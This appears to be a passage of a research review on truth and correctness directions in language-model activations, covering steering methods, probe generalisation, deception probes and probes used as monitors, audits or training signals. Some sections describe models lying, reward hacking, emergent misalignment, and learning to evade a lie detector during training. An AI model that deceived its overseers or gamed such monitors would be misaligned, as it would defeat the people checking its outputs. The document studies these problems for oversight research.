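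Grading is another weakness of work on TruthfulQA. In the steering experiment described earlier, Cho and colleagues counted an answer as right if it shared more words with the listed right answers than with the listed wrong ones. Different wording could therefore change the score even if the model's claim stayed the same.

Later work suggests that the method is unreliable on other tasks. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) tried it with three newer models on three sets of maths problems, and accuracy fell in eight of the nine cases. They were comparing it with their own method, so they had less reason to make it work well, but some losses were very large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's drop from 42.4% to 23.6% on competition problems. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) describes steering in general as often unreliable or counterproductive,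 and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that steering can get worse even when the data change only modestly.

### CORAL: rescoring the options

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report more consistent gains, but their method does not change the model's activations. It applies to multiple-choice questions. A small neural network reads the model's activations for each option and predicts how far the model's probability for that option is from the ideal, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. If p_j is the original probability of option j and r_j is the predicted correction, centred so that the corrections sum to zero, the new probability is proportional to

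max(p_j + γr_j, 0),

where γ sets the strength. Miao and colleagues call this steering, but it is closer to using a probe to choose among answers. It can show that a correctness signal carries over to new tasks, but not that the model itself uses the signal.

The network was trained on 10,000 questions about common sense and reading passages, then applied to four other tests without refitting. The table shows accuracy before and after the network was applied.

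| Test | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 61.9% → 73.5% | 64.3% → 74.4% | 54.2% → 63.8% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 50.4% → 63.2% | 49.8% → 65.4% | 48.0% → 62.8% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 81.2% → 82.4% | 77.6% → 81.4% | 76.4% → 82.0% |
| Math-MC (maths problems) | 44.9% → 45.7% | 56.8% → 58.0% | 40.0% → 43.7% |

The average gain is about 7.6 percentage points. The 14% that Miao and colleagues report is relative to the starting accuracy.

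The gains were largest on the two science tests, which cover a different subject from the training questions but have a similar format and need similar reasoning. They were smaller on HellaSwag, whose answer options are much longer than those in training. Maths is the most demanding of the four tests because it needs a different kind of reasoning, and accuracy on it rose by only 0.8 to 3.8 points. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the signal depends partly on the task.

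Calibration improved in all twelve cases, even where accuracy hardly changed. On the maths problems, the average gap between Mistral's confidence and its accuracy fell from 20.2 points to 3.2. The network was evidently much better at estimating how likely the model's answers to these problems were to be correct than at finding the correct ones.

The starting accuracies come from choosing the option whose words have the highest probability under the model. As with Armstrong and colleagues' results, this is a weak baseline, and some of the gain may come only from correcting for the wording of the options. Miao and colleagues compare CORAL with other methods, but not with a network trained on shuffled labels or one given the options without the question. Either comparison would help show how much of the gain depends on information about which answer is correct.

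Their comparisons with other methods also look unreliable. For all three models, the accuracy they list for inference-time intervention is 91.6% of each model's accuracy without steering on HellaSwag and 61.4% on Math-MC. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree so closely.

The signal seems to be spread widely through the activations. Removing any one of 300 sparse-autoencoder features had almost no effect, and predictions kept improving as a probe used more dimensions, up to 100. A single correctness direction is still possible, because one direction can combine many weak signals. In fact, linear probes did about as well as the neural network.

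### COMPASS: getting the model to show its working

Dutta and colleagues steered the activations and got large gains in maths. They told each model to answer problems without explanation, and recorded every attention head's activation at the end of the prompt. A head's correctness direction is the difference between its mean activation on problems the model then got right and its mean activation on those it got wrong.

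They chose which heads to steer by each head's likely effect on the first word of the reply. Let p₊ be how often each token comes first in right answers, and p₋ how often it comes first in wrong ones. If W is the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores and δ is what steering a head adds to the residual stream, the head's score is

s = (p₊ − p₋)·Wδ.

The eight highest-scoring heads, all in the last few layers, do the most to make the model begin its reply the way it does when it answers correctly. In one example, correct answers tended to begin with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign.

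The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems.

| Model | Answering directly | Inference-time intervention | COMPASS | Asked to show its working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% | 96.1% |

The steered replies open with phrases such as "To find the total milk collected" and then work through the sum. They are longer than the direct answers but shorter than the ones the models write when asked to show their working. So the direction probably improves accuracy by making the model calculate before it answers. This doesn't require the model to have an internal signal for correctness, and it would do little for a question such as when a painter was born.

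The controls are good. On competition problems, steering the chosen heads raised Llama's accuracy from 40.8% to 45.0%. Steering random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. Reversing the direction on GSM8K cut accuracy from 65.0% without steering in that experiment to 46.8%. These comparisons lack one obvious control, which is to start the reply with the word "To" and leave the activations alone. If that worked as well, the correctness direction would be unnecessary.

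Dutta and colleagues also tested transfer, but only between sets of maths problems with much the same format and kind of reasoning. Steering with heads and directions from GSM8K raised accuracy on altered versions of the same problems from 60.4% to 71.1% in Llama and from 65.6% to 80.4% in Qwen. Steering with those from one set of competition problems raised accuracy on a harder set from 35.4% to 49.1% in Qwen, but only from 21.5% to 22.7% in Llama, whose replies became twice as long.

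### Steering code towards passing its tests

The most positive result for code comes from *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering* (ICML 2026), which reports that a single direction controls whether programs written by two Qwen2.5-Coder models pass their tests. On MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, adding the direction raised the pass rate by up to 15.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 11.0% in the 7-billion-parameter model. Subtracting it lowered the rate by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

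These are the best results among the settings tried, and it is unclear from the abstract whether the percentages are percentage points or relative changes. If the model originally passed half its tests, a relative gain of 15.6% would be only 7.8 percentage points. The abstract also mentions no comparison with random directions and no other kind of task. The results show that a direction can affect success on one benchmark, but they don't establish that it works elsewhere.

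Miglani and colleagues steered DiffuCoder on the same benchmark and compared the effect with that of ten random directions.

| Direction added | Programs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 43.3% |
| Random (average of ten) | 42.9% |
| Towards passing | 38.8% |
| Towards failing | 29.8% |

Steering towards failure did more damage than steering towards success, so the direction is related to correctness, but neither improved the programs. One proposed explanation is that a single direction is too general to repair programs that need different fixes, such as a different loop condition in one and a different algorithm in another.

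Steering can also break more programs than it fixes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), steering towards correctness fixed 4.04% of incorrect programs but broke 14.66% of correct ones. At those rates, steering would raise overall accuracy only for a model that got more than 78% of its programs wrong.

Steering may work better with narrower targets. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, studied how models predict what type of data a variable holds. They found that models have a mechanism for this that often fails to activate on unfamiliar programs, and that steering can activate it. Models use the same mechanism for Python and TypeScript, so the effect generalizes somewhat across languages, but the reasoning is the same in both.

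### Cases where steering should have worked

Steering could fail to improve answers because the model didn't know the right ones or because the researchers found a poor direction. Two studies address these explanations fairly well.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* tried to correct Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to medical exam questions that the model got right in at least 60% of its attempts. The study tested 29 ways of steering on 1,273 test questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Adding the general direction from wrong answers to right ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The same code successfully steered the model's refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to explain these results.

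Steering changed between 38% and 56% of the model's answers in the settings examined, but it shifted them towards one option, as one would expect if the same steering favours the same answer on every question. Results on science and maths exam questions were similar.

Removing the direction associated with the targeted errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. So the direction seems to matter for answering, even though adding it doesn't help. The model may use the direction itself, or removing it may also remove other information that the model uses.

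In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried harder to find a good direction. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to combine six numbers into a target and to backtrack from dead ends. A program can check every position in this game, so they knew at each step whether the target was still reachable. Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the model's working.

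They then steered with directions from probes, from differences of means, and from a search for the vector that made right answers most likely. In one comparison on 256 problems, the difference of means corrected five answers and spoiled four, while the vector from the search corrected five and spoiled three. Steering more often changed more answers, mostly for the worse. The search's failure is the most informative result because the search looked directly for a vector that would help, rather than relying on a probe. Steering with a fixed vector failed here even though the activations clearly carried the information, but larger models may behave differently.

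Steering may work better when the change depends on the question. The medical study also trained a small network to compute a different change for each activation, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong.

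## What such a direction could and could not do for oversight

An overseer could read a correctness direction to see which answers to doubt, even if steering along it rarely fixes an answer. A probe fitted on questions people can check, such as school science, would also have to work on questions they cannot check, such as whether a long new proof is sound. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation.

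Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers often have a second model read it and flag trouble. This source of evidence is weakening, so demand for internal signals is growing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. Drawing on that testing, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. AISI's companion post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

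OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue. Better pretraining lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can give them more control over what they write.

### Why easy questions leave the probe's target open

As Herrmann and Levinstein pointed out, testing a probe on settled facts can't show which of several properties it has learned. The three that matter most for oversight are being true, sounding true, and being something a human reviewer would approve. In the table's five examples, the reviewer can look up facts but can't find every error in a proof.

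| Statement | True | Sounds true | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Renaissance began in Japan | No | No | No |
| A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there | Yes | No | Yes |
| People use only 10% of their brains | No | Yes | No |
| A surprising false theorem, with an error in its proof that nobody finds | No | No | Yes |

Training data like the Paris and Renaissance statements can't distinguish the three properties. Researchers can add statements like those about Mercury and the brain, which a probe for plausibility would get wrong. But they can't add statements that a probe for approval would get wrong, because the people who write the labels wrongly believe statements like the theorem and would label them "true".

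*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen and Belrose, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of probe, using terms from Paul Christiano and colleagues. A "human simulator" outputs what a human labeller would say, and a "direct translator" outputs what the model itself represents as true.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which pretrained models are much better than people. Five annotators' labels for the training examples were perfectly consistent, but only 53.8% were right.

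The paper's own method uses no human labels and instead looks for a set of labels that fit together according to the model. It has a different weakness, because it can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models themselves learn to judge truth or plausibility from easy examples. They used OLMo 3, a family of open models with publicly released checkpoints (copies saved during training). Each prompt contained labelled examples of obvious truths and falsehoods, followed by a surprising truth or a common misconception for the model to judge.

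During pretraining, some checkpoints judged by what was true, later ones judged by what sounded true, and then the models recovered. A related test used sums whose answers ran 1, 2, 3 and checked whether the model would calculate the next sum or continue the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model was 81% accurate after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so they would not have revealed the change.

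Wen and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so their results don't show whether a truth direction changed or the models just stopped using it. Still, a probe fitted on the same easy examples could also learn either rule. An overseer would be wise to repeat the tests on surprising cases for every new version of a model.

### Testing probes on harder questions

Researchers can test a probe on a model trained to give wrong answers to questions whose right answers they know, since they can't test it on questions without known answers.

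Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned 24 models to judge addition problems as one of two characters would: Alice, who is always right, or Bob, who adds one to the first digit of every answer, so that he thinks 3 + 29 is 42. They trained probes on Alice's easy problems, in which the shorter number has at most two digits, and tested them on Bob's hard problems, in which it has at least four. The probes therefore had to generalize both to harder problems and to a context in which the model's output was systematically wrong.

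A difference-of-means probe had the highest average AUROC for the true answer, at 0.81, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression. The models' own outputs scored 0.89 on Alice's hard sums. Burns and colleagues' CCS method scored only 0.53 when trained on unlabelled sums from both characters. The supervised probes generally tracked the correct arithmetic rather than Bob's opinion, although some in later layers tracked the character's opinion.

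This was an encouraging early result, but Bob's errors are an unusually favourable case. His answer is the correct sum with one digit changed, so the model may have to compute the correct sum before it can apply his rule. A model that is wrong for some other reason may never compute the correct answer, in which case a probe could not find it.

Mallen and Belrose also tried to detect when a model had stopped tracking the truth, without using the correct answers. They recorded the normal pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy sums, then flagged sums with an unusual pattern. This separated Bob's hard sums from Alice's with an AUROC above 0.99 in the best cases, though some of that success may come from the unfamiliar name in the prompt.

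Later tests on more varied material went less well. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied Llama base models. They trained an easy-to-hard probe on simple number comparisons, then tested whether it could pick the correct one of two solutions to a GSM8K maths problem. They also tested prompting methods and probes trained without labels.

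Canavan and colleagues then added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that agreement lowers accuracy more because it stands out more in the model's activations.

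Another dataset contained political statements, each with a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt was about accuracy, the predictions of nearly every method, including the easy-to-hard probe, matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels.

With Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained on number comparisons also separated safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones surprisingly well, with an AUROC of 0.87. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was only 0.67. A probe trained on easy cases can evidently work on a very different task, but it is hard to predict when it will.

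Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which have no correct answer. A good method would give the political statements middling scores, but every method scored them about as confidently as the maths. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model could answer the question. They warn that without labels, such failures may go unnoticed until they cause serious harm.

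### Whether a probe follows the facts or the role

A model playing a flat-earther is doing what the user asked when it says something false. An overseer would usually want a probe to flag the falsehood anyway.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built some of the best-known deception probes. They trained one on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and another on short scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive someone or to tell the truth. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, report that in the original tests such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones.

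Von Klinski and colleagues included these probes in the role-play tests described earlier. In the easier version, false answers follow a prompt that sets up the character and true answers follow an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In the harder version, both true and false answers follow the character's prompt.

Another test separates correctness from instruction-following. The model must give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

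| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenes with a motive to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
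| Answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt (Cundy and Gleave) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus instructions to answer wrongly (von Klinski and colleagues) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes in the table scored below 0.5 on the obedience test, so they ranked the wrong but obedient answer as more truthful. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest this happens because post-training teaches models to be honest, which makes lying a kind of disobedience. They avoid the problem by also training their probe on questions where the prompt demands a wrong answer but the labels still reflect the facts.

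Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, because the training data was designed to remove that confound. Its score of 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, but other confounds probably remain. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe was almost perfect on the obedience test and two similar tests, yet scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports more reassuring results with historical figures. It measures how a truth probe scores false claims that the figures would have believed, such as Charles Darwin's supposed belief that a luminiferous aether carries light. On the paper's scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones.

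Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on examples of a character's speech made it identify as the character 98% of the time but raised the probe's score for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. That brought the score to 0.43, which is fairly high, so these claims must have scored well above ordinary falsehoods even before training. The probe may respond partly to how plausible the claims sound, or to how often old texts assert them.

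The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe trained on plain true and false statements, and the similar probe in the table also worked fairly well under role-play. The probes that failed worst were trained using instructions to lie or a follow-up question. Sturgeon and colleagues also scored statements they supplied, whereas von Klinski and colleagues scored replies the models had written.

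Instructions to lie can also make a probe look more general than it is. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, and it detected lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0. But there were only 12 facts per subject, and every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the invitation rather than the lies. A version that could be transferred between model families averaged 0.933 on new families, but only 0.821 when the lies were also prompted differently.

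Lie detectors of this kind depend on a mismatch between what the model represents as true and what it says, so they can't detect a falsehood that training has led the model to represent as true. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that probes detected a model trained to lie 96% to 100% of the time but missed one the paper calls a fanatic.

### Use as a monitor

A monitor scores answers as the model produces them and flags suspicious ones for review. Its usefulness depends on both how good the probe is and how common false answers are.

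Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 2% of them, or 200, are false. A probe that catches 76% of the false answers and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones will flag 152 false answers and 490 true ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged answers are false. With a stricter threshold, the probe might catch 50% of the false answers and wrongly flag 1% of the true ones. It would then flag 100 false answers and 98 true ones, and miss the other 100 false answers.

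If the scores of true and false answers are normally distributed with equal spread, both of these settings are consistent with a single probe with an AUROC of about 0.95. Few of the correctness probes described earlier did that well on new tasks. The table also includes a probe with an AUROC of 0.80, under the same assumption.

| AUROC | True answers wrongly flagged | False answers caught (of 200) | Answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are false |
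|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 152 | 642 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 100 | 198 | 51% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 65 | 555 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 1% | 26 | 124 | 21% |

Even the weaker probe is useful for deciding what to review. Checking 555 answers at random would find about 11 false ones, while checking the 555 that the probe flags would find 65. But it would be reckless to treat an answer as safe because the probe did not flag it.

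Rare failures are even harder to pick out. If only 10 of the 10,000 answers were false, the better probe at its strict setting would flag 5 of them along with about 100 true answers.

These calculations also assume that the error rates are known and that a reviewer can check the flagged answers. Neither holds for questions that nobody can answer. An overseer would have to estimate the error rates from easier questions. If the better probe, at its strict setting, wrongly flagged 10% of true answers on the hard questions instead of 1%, it would produce 1,080 flags, 91% of them false alarms. The overseer might not notice the higher error rate, since nobody could tell which flags were wrong.

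A probe can still help in that situation. Mallen and Belrose point out that it need not be more accurate than other evidence, as long as it makes different mistakes. Two independent checks that each miss half of the false answers would together miss only a quarter. But the checks may well fail on the same answers. For example, truth probes missed many sycophantic lies, and AI judges are biased towards pleasing or polished answers.

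Monitors may work better when they target something narrower than truth in general, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating instead of doing the task. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and built probes to detect it in real time. People can often check afterwards whether an agent cheated, for instance by copying the answer key, so researchers can measure how well such a monitor works on the cases that matter. Linear probes also take very little compute, since each score requires only one dot product.

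### Use as an audit of training

Auditors look for what training has changed in a model. They can average over many statements, so errors on individual statements matter much less than they do in a monitor. A truth direction may follow what the model has learned to represent as true instead of the facts, which is a serious weakness in a monitor but useful in an audit.

For example, in *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of synthetic documents that gave different accounts of why people use AI assistants. In one set, most users want to help others, and in another, most want to exploit them. The other two describe users pursuing legitimate goals of their own or just completing a task.

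They fitted a truth direction on the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish translations, and then applied it to the trained copies. In each copy, the direction scored the account in that copy's training documents as more true than the other three accounts. The effect remained when they negated the claims. Since the four accounts contradict one another, the direction can't have been tracking the facts in every copy.

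An auditor could use such a direction to discover what a model had absorbed in training. What a model absorbs can also affect its behavior. After training on exploitative users, one copy of the model attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. A monitor using the same direction would probably have missed that copy's false claims about users.

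An audit may also reveal changes that rarely show in a model's answers. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models with emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. Their Llama 3.3 70B version gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, but false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible moved 0.28 towards true on the scale from false to true. That was more than five times as far as they moved after role-play training.

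Questioning the model would not have given the same result. When challenged, the misaligned model defended false claims 56% of the time. Llama models given a deeper form of character training defended their character's false beliefs slightly more often (62%), but the truth scores of those beliefs had risen by only 0.12. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of model defended different claims, but it suggests that the probe measures something other than a model's tendency to defend its claims.

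Training can move the truth direction itself. The directions before and after the harmful training had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe on the trained model, then checked that the original probe gave an equal or larger shift. An auditor should use both probes, because a change that appears with only one might occur because the direction moved.

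Auditing what training rewarded is harder, because the auditor may not know what to look for. Even when the candidates were a short list of words, the value axis of Jiang and colleagues only partly revealed which one training had favoured. A real auditor would have to search thousands of words and behaviours.

### Use as a training signal

Developers could also use a probe to decide which answers to reward, but the model may learn to satisfy the probe without becoming more truthful. Cundy and Gleave found that training with a lie detector can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

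They wrote roughly 65,000 conversations in which the prompt supplies some facts and the assistant can either report or contradict them. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and a company executive asks whether anything unusual has happened. A lie detector trained on 5% of the data helped label the rest. A truthful answer earned 1 point, a lie that the detector missed earned 2, and a lie it caught lost 1. These scores represent reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

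If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

The average reward for lying is more than the 1 point for honesty only when t is below one third. But a model can score higher by learning which lies the detector misses, because each of those earns the full 2 points. This may explain why evasion appeared even when the detector caught well over a third of the lies.

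The outcome depended on three conditions, the first of which was the detector's accuracy. Models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model learns from scores on its own responses, lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. When the detector caught 95%, one model lied 8% of the time.

How freely the model could explore during training also mattered. With DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of responses, the rate of lying stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. DPO doesn't run the detector on new responses the model generates during training, so the model has less opportunity to learn lies that the detector misses.

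The third condition was the strength of the penalty for moving away from an earlier, more honest version of the model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies about 90% of the time. With the weakest penalty, the answers all followed one template, which opened by sounding cautious and mentioning initial reports.

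The detector always read the original model's activations, not those of the model in training, so the evasion must have come from the wording of the answers. If a detector read the trained model's own activations, the model could also evade it by changing how it represents a lie.

One deceptive model evaded the detector only partly. Many of its lies scored just below the detector's threshold but well above honest answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend checking for this kind of evasion with a separate monitor that is kept out of training.

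Their main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and lies that plainly contradicted the prompt. They expect larger models to allow more accurate detectors, but also to need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected.
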